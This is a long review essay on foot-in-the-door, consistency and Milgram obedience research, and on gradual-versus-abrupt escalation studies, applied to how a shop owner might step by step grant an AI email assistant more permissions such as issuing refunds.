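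Refusing one request can also make people more likely to refuse the next. In the telephone experiment in Snyder and Cunningham's *To comply or not comply* (1975), callers asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. A different organisation then asked everyone to answer 30. People who had refused the 50 questions were less willing than people with no earlier request. They didn't owe the new organisation a concession, because it hadn't made one, so only the habit of saying no remained. An owner who has just turned down one vendor's overreaching assistant may therefore be less likely to accept the next vendor's assistant.

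### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Changing vendors would be a weak defence against the foot-in-the-door effect. Fern and colleagues found that the effect occurs whether the same person or different people make the two requests, and the billboard experiment used different people. An owner who let one vendor's AI send customer emails might be a little readier to let a competitor's AI issue refunds.

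Early meta-analyses found that the delay between the two requests made relatively little difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. Peter Reingen (1978) produced the effect within a single conversation by asking students a few survey questions about a heart charity before asking them to donate. Joseph Schwarzwald and colleagues (1983) produced it after two weeks, with a petition for a disabled people's social club followed by a request for money. Habituation, by contrast, fades after a pause. If an owner comes back from a two-week holiday and reads every approval prompt again but is still unusually willing to grant permissions, something other than habituation is making her willing.

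Similarity between the first and second requests seems to increase compliance. The safe-driving sign did better than the other three first requests, which all led to about 47% compliance, but with about twenty people in each group, that advantage is uncertain. Permissions for an AI agent tend to resemble one another by design. They come from one vendor, concern one assistant and often appear on the same settings page.

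Paying people for the first request can make them less likely to agree to the second. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (1979) telephoned people and asked for a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had heard the unpaid request, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of those with no earlier request and 33.3% of those who had been offered money. Burger's meta-analysis also found that rewards weaken the foot-in-the-door effect. The usual explanation is that people who are paid attribute their consent to the money, so they don't infer from it what sort of person they are.

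This result counts against the idea that foot-in-the-door drives grants of autonomy, because giving an AI permission nearly always brings a reward. The owner let the assistant write to customers to save herself an hour a day. By Zuckerman's logic, having that reason should make her no more willing to say yes to refunds, and possibly less willing. The effect should be stronger where the first grant brings her little, as in an unpaid trial of a feature she doesn't need.

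Dillard and colleagues found the effect more dependable when the requests served a good cause, and much of the later research is about charities. Patricia Pliner and colleagues (1974) gave residents of a small town stickers about cancer, which nobody refused to wear, and the next day those residents gave more to a cancer collection than others did. A shop owner deciding about refunds isn't supporting a cause of that kind. But a good cause isn't sufficient, since the blood-donor experiments failed despite having one.

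### Favours and permissions

In a randomised online experiment, more people complied with a customer-service chatbot's request for feedback when it had first made a smaller request. More human-like wording also raised compliance. The foot-in-the-door effect therefore doesn't seem to require a human to make the request, although giving feedback to a chatbot is still a favour.

Someone who grants a favour gives up something straight away, such as an afternoon or a donation, and then it is over. An owner can grant a permission with one click, and doing so usually saves her work, but the risk comes later and may fall on her customers. People in the charity experiments had to overcome reluctance to do something tiresome, whereas refusing a permission is often the tiresome option, because the owner then has to keep issuing the refunds herself. She may also feel no awkwardness about refusing a request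 on a settings page, and awkwardness is probably part of why people say yes to a stranger on the doorstep.

Granting a permission also produces evidence, which doing a favour mostly doesn't. After letting the assistant write to customers for three months, the shop owner knows a good deal about how it writes, whereas a woman who has answered eight questions about soap knows little more about whether it is safe to let the men into her house. Because participants had so little to learn, the experiments are useful for isolating the effect of the earlier request, but they are a poor guide to how much of an owner's growing acceptance comes from that effect.

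The distinction is imperfect, because letting strangers go through the cupboards for two hours and lending out a front yard are both permissions. Freedman and Fraser's requests were closer to a grant of autonomy than the donations and volunteering that dominate the later work. However, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski failed to reproduce the effect with the cupboard request in 2013. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig (1991) offer some support from a different kind of permission, access to private information. They found that telephone respondents became more willing to answer intrusive questions, such as how much they earned, after answering milder personal ones.

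Nearly all of these experiments stop after two requests. They don't show whether a third and a fourth would each add another thirteen acceptances in a hundred, or whether the whole effect comes from the first yes. This is a large gap in the evidence when the concern is two hundred small decisions.

A vendor could test the effect on real permissions fairly easily. It would let the assistant write to colleagues in every new account, but ask a random half of the owners for permission first and simply tell the other half. After a month, it would ask all the owners whether the assistant may also issue refunds. Both halves would have seen the assistant do the same work, so they would have had the same chance to learn whether it is reliable. If the owners who got the earlier request, including any who refused it, agreed to refunds more often, the request itself would explain the difference. With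 185 owners in each half, the vendor would have a good chance of detecting an effect of the usual size.

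## Self-perception and consistency as explanations

A vendor could show that an earlier request makes shop owners more willing to allow refunds without knowing why. Psychologists have mostly explained such effects by saying either that agreeing to the first request changes how people see themselves or that it makes them feel bound to continue.

### What a first yes might do

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, set out in 1967 and 1972, holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. If a neighbour signs a petition and nobody paid or pressed him, you conclude that he cares about the cause. Bem thought people reason about themselves in the same way, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. Someone who agrees to a small request and sees no outside pressure to explain it concludes that she is the kind of person who agrees to such things, so a larger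 request seems in character. *People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009) points out that Freedman and Fraser had already suggested much the same in 1966.

Robert Cialdini's explanation is that people want to act in line with what they have already said or done. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment and Consistency*, separate the wish to stay consistent with one's own idea of oneself from the wish to look consistent to others. They also cite Kurt Lewin, who argued in 1947 that simply making a decision affects later behaviour. The shop owner told her staff that the assistant would be writing to customers. On this account, refusing to let it handle refunds would feel like backing down, even if she hasn't come to see herself as someone who trusts software.

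The self-perception and consistency accounts overlap because people can want to act consistently with a new self-image. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, suggest that a changed self-image may raise compliance only in people who are motivated to be consistent with it. To separate the accounts, a test needs a narrower version of the consistency account, in which an earlier choice makes people more likely to comply later even if their self-image hasn't changed.

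### Payment, refusal and unrelated causes

Self-perception theory predicts that paying people for the first yes will weaken the effect, as it did in Zuckerman's telephone experiment. DeJong and Musilli (1982) found something similar without money. The effect shrank when a disabled person made the first request, presumably because people thought anyone would have helped. Commitment theorists usually hold that a choice binds only when people make it freely and without outside justification, according to Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, so their account also predicts that payment weakens the effect. Without that condition, payment shouldn't matter, because even a yes given for $1.50 would be binding.

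People who refuse the first request offer a better test. By Bem's reasoning, someone who turns a stranger down concludes that she isn't especially obliging, so she should be less willing to agree next time than if nobody had asked her before. The narrow version of consistency predicts no change, because she made no promise.

In Snyder and Cunningham's *To comply or not comply*, 33.3% of people with no earlier request agreed to answer 30 survey questions. Agreement was 51.9% among people first asked to answer 8 questions and 21.9% among those first asked to answer 50. The drop to 21.9% favours self-perception, but it is weaker evidence than the rise to 51.9%. In that group, 7 of 32 people agreed, and if the control group was about as large, chance alone would produce an 11-point gap roughly one time in three. Burger's meta-analysis gives the drop some support, since people in the studies he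 pooled also complied less after a first request so large that nearly everyone refused it. A defender of consistency could reply that a refusal is also a position people may want to stick to.

The accounts also make different predictions about unrelated requests. Signing a petition about California's beauty doesn't commit anyone to a position on road safety, so narrow consistency predicts little effect on a later road-safety request. Self-perception predicts a larger effect, because a broad new self-image, such as "I am someone who helps", would apply to both requests. The petition nearly tripled acceptance of the large safe-driving sign, which favours self-perception.

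Dolinski doubts that agreeing to one request could change such a broad self-image. He had 12 students keep a diary of every request they received for four days, and another 12 report theirs by text message for three. The diary group received an average of 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76% of them, while the text-message group received 11.8 and agreed to 62%. The two requests in foot-in-the-door experiments are 4.4 days apart on average. At these rates, a participant would receive another 40 to 50 requests in between and refuse 10 to 20 of them, so agreeing to one soap survey should have little effect on their self-image.

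His samples were tiny, but the argument depends only on the rough numbers. It poses a problem for self-perception as an explanation. A narrow self-image, such as "I let software do things for me", could last through a week of requests for directions and small change, but it couldn't explain why a petition about litter and scenery affects an answer about road safety. The week's other requests should erase a self-image broad enough to explain that effect. A narrow self-image would be enough to explain the shop owner's case, since both permissions concern the same assistant.

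### Measuring the change in self-image

William DeJong reviewed the early experiments in 1979 and found them largely consistent with self-perception. But Donald Gorassini and James Olson pointed out in 1995 that hardly any of the research had measured whether people's view of themselves changed. When Gorassini and Olson measured this, people who had fulfilled a first request rated themselves as more helpful but were no more likely to agree to a second one. Cialdini and Goldstein suggest that this may be because the same experimenter made both requests.

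Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, found evidence that self-image links agreeing to a small request with agreeing to a later one. An actor posing as another participant asked each real participant to sign an appeal on behalf of homeless people. The participants then rated their own altruism, and two days later a caller asked them to work on a food drive. Those paid $1 for signing rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers and volunteered less often. Those told that they were helpful people rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often. The differences in self-image statistically accounted for the differences in volunteering.

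Dolinski knew of no other experiment that had shown the whole chain. He also notes that researchers have detected the new self-image only immediately after the first request, never a day later. It may fade quickly, or the questionnaire may create it by making people think about their own character. Studies also disagree about which trait changes. The passers-by in Dolinski's study rated themselves as more submissive but not more altruistic, while Gorassini and Olson found an increase in helpfulness but not in submissiveness.

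Labels allow a cleaner comparison because they can change what people believe about themselves without changing what they did. *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) describes an experiment in which some donors were told they were charitable and some people who refused to give were told they were uncharitable, while the rest were not labelled. When a second charity asked, the labelled donors gave more than the unlabelled donors, and the labelled refusers gave less than the unlabelled refusers. All the donors had already given, so feeling bound by that gift can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of donors. A vendor who congratulates the shop owner on being "a confident delegator" is using this kind of label.

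### People who don't care to be consistent

If a desire for consistency contributes to the foot-in-the-door effect, the effect should be stronger in people who value consistency. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) developed a questionnaire to measure this preference and found the effect only among people who scored high. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) reported two follow-up studies, of 102 and 178 students. When the researchers drew attention to the students' earlier helpfulness, high scorers became more likely to agree to the second request. In the second study, low scorers became less likely to agree than if they had never received the first request.

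Low scorers had the same evidence of their own helpfulness and acted against it, so inferring that one is helpful isn't enough to produce the foot-in-the-door effect. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the effect in students with a clear idea of who they are, which suggests that self-image matters as well. The simplest reading of both results is that people need a self-image that agreeing to the first request can change, and a wish to live up to it.

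A small average effect could therefore conceal large effects in opposite directions. If half of shop owners became 36 points more likely to allow refunds after an earlier yes, and the other half became 10 points less likely, the average would rise by only 13 points, about the size found in the pooled experiments. If a vendor kept asking, some owners would eventually grant nearly everything, while others would become more resistant.

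### Several processes at once

In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) concluded that no single mechanism explains the results. Burger names six processes that a first request may set off: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, attributions (the reasons people find for what they did) and reactance (the urge to resist pressure). Whether the procedure works depends on their combined effect. For example, if self-perception raised acceptance by 15 points and reactance lowered it by 20, the first request would reduce acceptance by 5 points.

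In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the foot-in-the-door effect fail by varying who made the second request and when. Compliance rose if a different person asked, or if the same person waited two days, but not if the same person asked again at once. Cialdini and Goldstein attribute this to reciprocity, because someone who has just received a favour isn't yet entitled to ask for another. This resistance isn't inevitable. Reingen got the foot-in-the-door effect within one conversation, and Guadagno's high scorers overcame the resistance when reminded of their earlier help.

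This makes sense of the mixed results, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Because its six processes push in different directions, some combination of them can account for almost any result afterwards. The theory becomes testable only when researchers change one process at a time and predict the direction of the effect in advance, as Chartrand and colleagues did with timing. If people treat software as they treat a person, a prompt about refunds that appears seconds after the owner has allowed customer emails should be accepted less often than the same prompt a month later. This prediction covers only resistance, since a month also gives her time to see how the assistant performs.

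### When a small act replaces a larger one

A small act sometimes seems to take the place of a larger one. Fish and Kaplan (1974), in *Does a “Foot-in-the-Door” Get You in or out?*, expected an active first step to increase later compliance and a passive, low-effort one to reduce it. Among 151 people, they found only the reduction. They proposed that a first step increases later compliance when it takes effort and people cared little about the matter beforehand. They thought people who already care and do something effortless are more likely to feel they have done their part. They said that no explanation satisfactorily fit all the results.

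Research on token support, such as wearing a badge or liking a post, bears on whether an audience strengthens commitment. The consistency account predicts that it does, because other people can notice a change of course. Self-perception theory gives an audience no special role, but someone who suspects that she agreed only to look good can attribute her agreement to the audience rather than to her own views. Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found that people who had shown support privately went on to help more than people who had shown it publicly, and argued that public supporters had already satisfied their wish to look good. But Moussaoui and colleagues note that in two of those studies, people who had shown support did not help significantly more or less than people who had done nothing, so the evidence that token support reduces later help is weak.

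Moussaoui and colleagues suspected that the effect of a first act depends on its motive. In their first study, 184 students at a Swiss university read a story about either helping an old person or impressing a job interviewer. The researchers then asked some of them to wear a badge supporting blood donation, and asked all of them to volunteer for a campaign. After the story about helping, the badge multiplied the odds of volunteering by about four, which would raise a rate of 20% to 50%. After the interview story, it made no detectable difference. But the gap between these two results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and 68% of the people who took a badge never wore it. Across three pooled studies, a first act generally increased support when people had helping in mind, and had no effect or a negative one when they wanted to impress.

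In a related effect called moral licensing, a good deed leaves people feeling entitled to a worse one. Monin and Miller (2001) found that people who had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job suited a man better. Blanken and colleagues (2015) pooled 91 studies and found a small to medium effect, though it was larger in published than in unpublished studies.

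Substitution would slow the growth of AI autonomy. An owner who turned on automatic drafts mainly to be able to say her shop uses AI may not want to go further. Licensing could speed it up if the good deed is an act of caution. If she has spent an afternoon reviewing the assistant's settings, she may feel entitled to approve the next three requests without checking them. Both are guesses, since the experiments concern charity and prejudice rather than software.

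### An employee and a manager

None of these experiments involved AI permissions, so applying their results to the email assistant is an inference. Suppose the owner tells a new clerk to let the assistant write to customers. Self-perception predicts little drift because the clerk has an obvious outside reason for using it, and narrow consistency predicts little because he made no free choice. If he nevertheless favours automatic refunds three months later, calibrated trust or a shifted baseline would explain this better.

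Suppose a manager promises at a staff meeting that the assistant will transform customer service by spring. Consistency predicts the most drift here, because refusing to let the assistant handle refunds in March would look like a retreat. Self-perception predicts no more drift than if he had made the same decision alone in his office. The token-support research suggests, however, that if he spoke up mainly to seem modern, the speech may have been enough for him, and he may not care what the assistant does next.

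A company could test these predictions when it introduces an assistant to its staff, by assigning people at random to four groups:

- Managers instruct people to let the assistant write to customers.
- Managers invite people to allow this if they wish.
- Managers give the same invitation, and anyone who accepts gets a message calling them a confident delegator.
- Managers give the same invitation and ask people to tell their team what they decided.

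Everyone would receive the same monthly report of the assistant's errors. Someone from another department would then ask them whether the assistant may issue refunds. The researchers would analyze the answers of everyone assigned to each group, including those who declined the invitation. The label should raise acceptance more than the plain invitation does if self-image drives acceptance, and telling the team should do the same if public commitment drives it. Both accounts predict the lowest acceptance among people acting under instruction.

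Each group would need well over 185 people, because the plain invitation should already produce part of the effect, making the differences between groups smaller and harder to detect. The researchers should also give a self-image questionnaire to a random half of each group. If the label worked only among people who filled in the questionnaire, Dolinski's suspicion that the measurement creates the change would be right.

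## Step-by-step escalation in Milgram's obedience experiments

Foot-in-the-door experiments nearly always stop after two requests, so they can't show the effect of a long series. In experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to take up to thirty steps in a single session. Some psychologists have since argued that so many people continued to the end because the steps were small.

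### Thirty switches

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The learner sat in the next room, strapped to a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer.

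The fake shock generator had thirty switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". After each mistake the teacher had to move up one switch and announce the voltage before pressing it. He had already felt a real 45-volt shock and had pressed switches up to 105 volts in a practice run. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one. He made no complaint until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told teachers to treat silence as a wrong answer.

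If a teacher balked, the experimenter had four prods to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session only if the man still refused after the fourth. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450 volts, many of them sweating and trembling. Fourteen Yale students who had read a detailed description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would do so.

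### Gilbert's argument

In 1981 the psychologist S. J. Gilbert argued that the graded series of shocks helped produce this obedience because it gave people no clear point at which to refuse. Someone who has just given a 210-volt shock will struggle to say why 225 volts is wrong, and if 225 is wrong, 210 probably was too. Each shock becomes a precedent for the next, a pattern that Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) call a "multiple foot-in-the-door" in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*.

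Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment but never varied the steps, so nobody can use his data to test whether small steps increased obedience. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to the maximum shock, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. They identified eight factors that affected obedience, such as how directive the experimenter was and how far he was from the teacher, but they couldn't assess step size. Milgram's 1963 paper offers nine reasons for the high obedience. Small steps aren't among them, although he does mention that participants had committed themselves by volunteering.

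In 2016, Dolinski and Grzyb published a direct test, *One serious shock versus gradated series of shocks*, which compared people asked to give gradually increasing shocks with people asked to give a severe shock straight away. A year later, they cited it when they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the multiple foot-in-the-door explanation empirically. This doesn't refute the explanation, and because the shortened procedure ended at 150 volts, the study can't show how many people would give 450 volts as their first shock. The role of gradation in Milgram's results is therefore an inference, and the one direct test didn't support it.

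Even a large difference between men who worked up to 300 volts and men asked to start there would be hard to interpret. In the 1963 version, a man who reached 300 volts had given nineteen shocks without hearing a complaint, which was some evidence that the learner could bear them. Milgram noted that participants might take the learner's continued answers as a sign that he was still willing to take part. A man asked to start at 300 volts would have no such evidence, and might refuse because he knew less rather than because he had skipped the steps. To give both groups the same information, the researchers would have to let him watch someone else give the first nineteen shocks.

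The usual explanations of the foot-in-the-door effect also fit Milgram's procedure badly. They predict that payment and instruction both weaken the effect, yet Milgram paid his participants $4.50 and told them what to do. He tested 43 Yale undergraduates without pay and got very similar results. If self-perception had caused the obedience, the unpaid students should have continued to higher shock levels, though they may have differed in other ways from the postal clerks and salesmen in the paid sample.

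The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* reports that very few people went to the maximum in versions that let the teacher choose the shock level. In the pooled analysis, the most powerful factor was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the voltage. Teachers who could choose had the same thirty switches, 15 volts apart, and mostly didn't move up them. Small steps alone were not enough to produce escalation, and the experimenter had to keep telling people to continue.

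### Where people stopped

If momentum from earlier shocks were the main reason participants continued, refusals should be spread thinly across the shock levels or become steadily rarer as the shocks increased. Milgram's 1963 figures show the levels at which participants refused.

| Last shock given | People who stopped there | Share of those who got that far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 285 volts | 0 of 40 | 0% |
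| 300 volts (learner pounds on the wall) | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts (he pounds again) | 4 of 35 | 11.4% |
| 330 volts | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| 345 volts | 1 of 29 | 3.4% |
| 360 volts | 1 of 28 | 3.6% |
| 375 volts | 1 of 27 | 3.7% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 0 of 26 | 0% |

Nine of the fourteen men who refused to continue stopped right after one of the two shocks that made the learner pound on the wall. Refusals then became rarer, as Gilbert would predict. But they would also have become rarer if the men most inclined to refuse had already left.

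Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined eight of Milgram's experiments and found that people in all of them were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Experiments with more refusals at 150 volts had less obedience overall, and this was not true of any other voltage. Refusal was not associated with the learner's increasingly desperate expressions of pain.

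The step from 135 to 150 volts is no bigger than any other, and both switches are labelled "Strong Shock". In the 1963 version, where the learner said nothing at 150 volts, all forty men went past it. The request to be released must therefore have mattered more than the voltage. A fixed rule can explain this, but a smoothly shifting baseline can't, because a person who has adapted to 135 volts has no special reason to balk at 150. Those who stopped seem to have judged by the kind of act rather than the size of the step. Packer suggests they thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

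The gradual increase in voltage might still matter for everyone else. In the version that Milgram later used as his standard, 33 of 40 people went past 150 volts, and 26 of them continued to the end. An average of about 1% of the people still taking part refused at each of the remaining twenty switches. These figures fit two explanations. Overriding the learner's request once may have made it easier to override him again, or the 26 may have been willing to obey from the start, in which case the earlier shocks changed nothing.

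### Replications that end at 150 volts

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) ended the session at 150 volts. Burger reasoned that participants' behaviour at that point was a fair guide to what they would do later, because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone to the end. After the 150-volt shock the learner demanded to be let out, and Burger recorded whether the participant was prepared to go on. In the basic condition 28 of 40 (70%) were, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Participants who first saw somebody else refuse obeyed about as often as those who didn't.

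*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Dolinski, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) used a similar procedure with 80 people in Poland, half of them women, and 90% pressed the tenth button. This rate is not directly comparable with Burger's lower one because the two teams defined obedience differently. Someone who stopped after pressing the 150-volt switch and hearing the learner's protest would count as obedient in the Polish study but disobedient in Burger's.

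The Polish researchers have since softened the procedure further. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), they left out the learner's demand to be released. In the ordinary condition, 36 of 40 people reached 150 volts, a high rate that is unsurprising given that nobody asked them to stop.

Stopping early makes these experiments humane but prevents them from testing late escalation. Had Milgram ended his 1963 version at 150 volts, he would have recorded 100% obedience and missed the fourteen men who refused at 300 volts or later. Alan Elms, who assisted Milgram in 1961, cautioned in Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) that researchers can't directly compare absolute levels of obedience under the two maximum voltages. Multiplying Burger's 70% by Milgram's 79% gives an estimate that 55% of Burger's participants would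 have reached 450 volts. But the 79% comes from people in the 1960s, and the calculation assumes that it applies to Burger's participants, which a test of escalation would need to find out. If small steps do build momentum, most of it would develop over the twenty switches that the replications leave out.

### Other reasons to keep going

Milgram argued that people obey because they enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this account "increasingly unconvincing". When Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves.

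The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead propose "engaged followership", the idea that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of the science. Participants' responses to the experimenter's prods offer some support for this view over blind obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski report that the first three prods, which sound like requests or appeals to the experiment, generally worked, while the fourth, the only outright order, always led to refusal. They argue, however, that the fourth prod also broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. That explanation fits their own studies better than Milgram's 1963 paper, in which he describes telling the men only that they could keep the money whatever happened.

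Other evidence for engaged followership is thin. Social psychologists read descriptions of Milgram's versions and rated how strongly participants would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where they expected more identification with the experimenter. But they expected participants in the standard version to identify more with the learner, and obedience there was among the highest. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged five versions with professional actors and interviewed them about whom they identified with, but there were only 14 actors, about three per version. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with commercial market research.

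Perhaps many participants didn't believe the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by one of Milgram's assistants and found that, in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower maximum shocks on average than those who had doubts. But people who gave the final shock had a motive to claim afterwards that they never believed it was real, so the doubts may be partly an excuse. Milgram reported that participants rated the last few shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale of painfulness. Newshub (2017) reported that all but one of the 80 participants in Poland said they believed they were delivering painful punishments.

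Disbelief matters here because it resembles calibrated trust. A participant who reasoned that Yale would never let him electrocute the learner was right, and he continued because he understood what a university would allow. To the extent that participants thought this way, Milgram's results are not evidence of momentum or a shifted standard.

Fear of a confrontation may explain more than any of these. Milgram observed that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter face to face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of his versions in which an average of 54.6% of people went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.3% when it didn't. *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity* (Dolinski and Grzyb, 2024) describes the participant as caught between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter,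 both of which he wants to avoid. The study randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements that varied who sat near whom, and people obeyed more when the authority was close (Medical Xpress, 2024).

When the same researchers put a robot in the experimenter's place, 90 percent of participants followed all its instructions up to 150 volts, according to Science in Poland, a news service. That equals the rate for a human experimenter in 2017, but it is weak evidence that people obey robots as readily as they obey humans. Nearly everyone obeys in the shortened procedure, which leaves little room to detect whether a robot is more persuasive. Participants may also have felt that they were obeying the university that had set the robot up. Most importantly for AI autonomy, following a robot's instructions is different from letting a machine act on its own.

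### From shocks to permissions

The shop owner deciding about refunds faces less social pressure than Milgram's participants did, because no experimenter is sitting near her. She can close the settings page without offending anyone and take a month to decide, while the participants had minutes. Her situation is closer to the versions of the experiment in which people could stop without a confrontation, where few went to the end. An employee whose manager stands at his desk and asks him to switch on the next feature is more like Milgram's participants.

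Milgram's participants also knew where the series led, because all thirty labelled switches were in view from the beginning. Each man also had to say every voltage aloud. This makes the experiment a poor model of a shifting baseline. The owner can forget that her assistant once only drafted replies, and she can't see what the vendor will propose in two years.

Milgram's participants had to do something worse to another person with each switch they pressed, and the conflict made them tremble. An owner who gives an AI more permissions doesn't face that conflict, because she does less herself, she usually hopes to benefit, and the harm may never happen. In a variation closer to delegation, the participant read out the words while another supposed volunteer pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. Having somebody else do the harmful act seems to have removed a reason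 to refuse. If letting software act has the same effect, the owner's resistance would fall when she first delegates, without a long series of steps.

The pattern of refusals applies to AI autonomy better than the obedience rates do. People rarely stopped while nobody objected, and they stopped most often when the person affected first said no. In the shop, the equivalent is a customer complaining that the assistant has treated him unfairly. A complaint may do more to make the owner reconsider than any particular level of autonomy, but it may not reach her if she has also let the assistant answer complaints by itself.

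## Experiments that compare gradual with abrupt change

Milgram gave everyone the same thirty small steps, so his results can't show what people would have done without them. To find out, researchers have to vary only the route to the same end point, taking one group there gradually and the other all at once. If one group accepts the end point more often, the end point itself can't explain the difference, but what people learned on the way might.

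### Pennies in a jar

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), the best-known study of this kind, reported that people accept others' cheating more readily when it grows gradually. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper, but its design comes close to the comparison needed to test for drift.

Participants played a role like an auditor's. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar of pennies and an estimate of its value. They either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that it was within 10% of the true value. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates.

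Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved. A computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, against an expected fine of 50 cents, so people who cared only about money had a slight reason to approve everything. Later studies changed these incentives.

| Study | People | Approvers earned money for | Approval after gradual rise | Approval after jump |
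|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Taking part | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | Judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants also estimated the money themselves after twelve rounds. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the other group's was $10.23, so the gradual rise had slightly changed how much money people saw in the jar. For $14 to be within 10% of the truth, the jar would have to hold at least $12.73. If the estimates followed a bell curve, only about one person in nine in the gradual group believed it held that much. Yet 59% of the group had approved the estimate in round 12, so most of those who approved it probably didn't believe it. When the fourth study paid people only for being right, the gap between the groups shrank to 16 points,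 close to what the changed estimates alone would produce.

The third study looked for signs that people hadn't noticed the cheating. The gradual group took 5.6 seconds per decision and the other group 7.4. The gradual group also formed fewer words about dishonesty when completing word fragments, one of which could become either "fraud" or "fruit".

But the two groups had different information. Nobody told them whether their decisions were right, so the estimates were their main clue to what $10 in pennies looks like. One group saw ten accurate estimates before the jump, while the other saw estimates that grew steadily more misleading. People in the gradual group who sensibly learned from the estimates would therefore have ended up with a worse idea of what $10 in pennies looks like than people in the abrupt group. The shop owner would be in a similar position if she judged her assistant by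 its own reports.

The first study also has a result that fits poorly with a moving baseline. In round 11, 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate of $14.02, but 61% approved $14.01 in the next round. Round 11 was another 40-cent step for this group, like those before it. The jar may have looked emptier in the round 11 photograph.

These results are now weak evidence. Bazerman reported on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication of one representative study, in which he took part, did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. FORRT's *Failed replications* lists only one replication attempt, which also failed but may be the same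 one.

Fraud allegations about Gino's other work are a wider reason for caution. *Ted-talking purveyors of fake data who write books about lying and rule-breaking* (2023), a blog post, recounts that Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson published what they called evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino co-wrote. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and Gino has denied committing fraud.

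### When people cheat for themselves

Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, studied people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of other people's. They raised the payoff from cheating, or the opportunities for it, to the same final level either gradually or abruptly. According to a summary in Reeck and Ariely's *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), people cheated most in the final round when the increase had been gradual. In a questionnaire just before that round, the gradual group also made more excuses for cheating, and these excuses statistically accounted for the extra dishonesty.

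The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that, in one of the experiments, researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. A vendor could use this approach by asking the shop owner what might go wrong with automatic refunds before she answers the request. Reeck and Ariely also found that gradual change made people more likely to end up cheating all the time, but they reanalysed published data, so this isn't a new replication.

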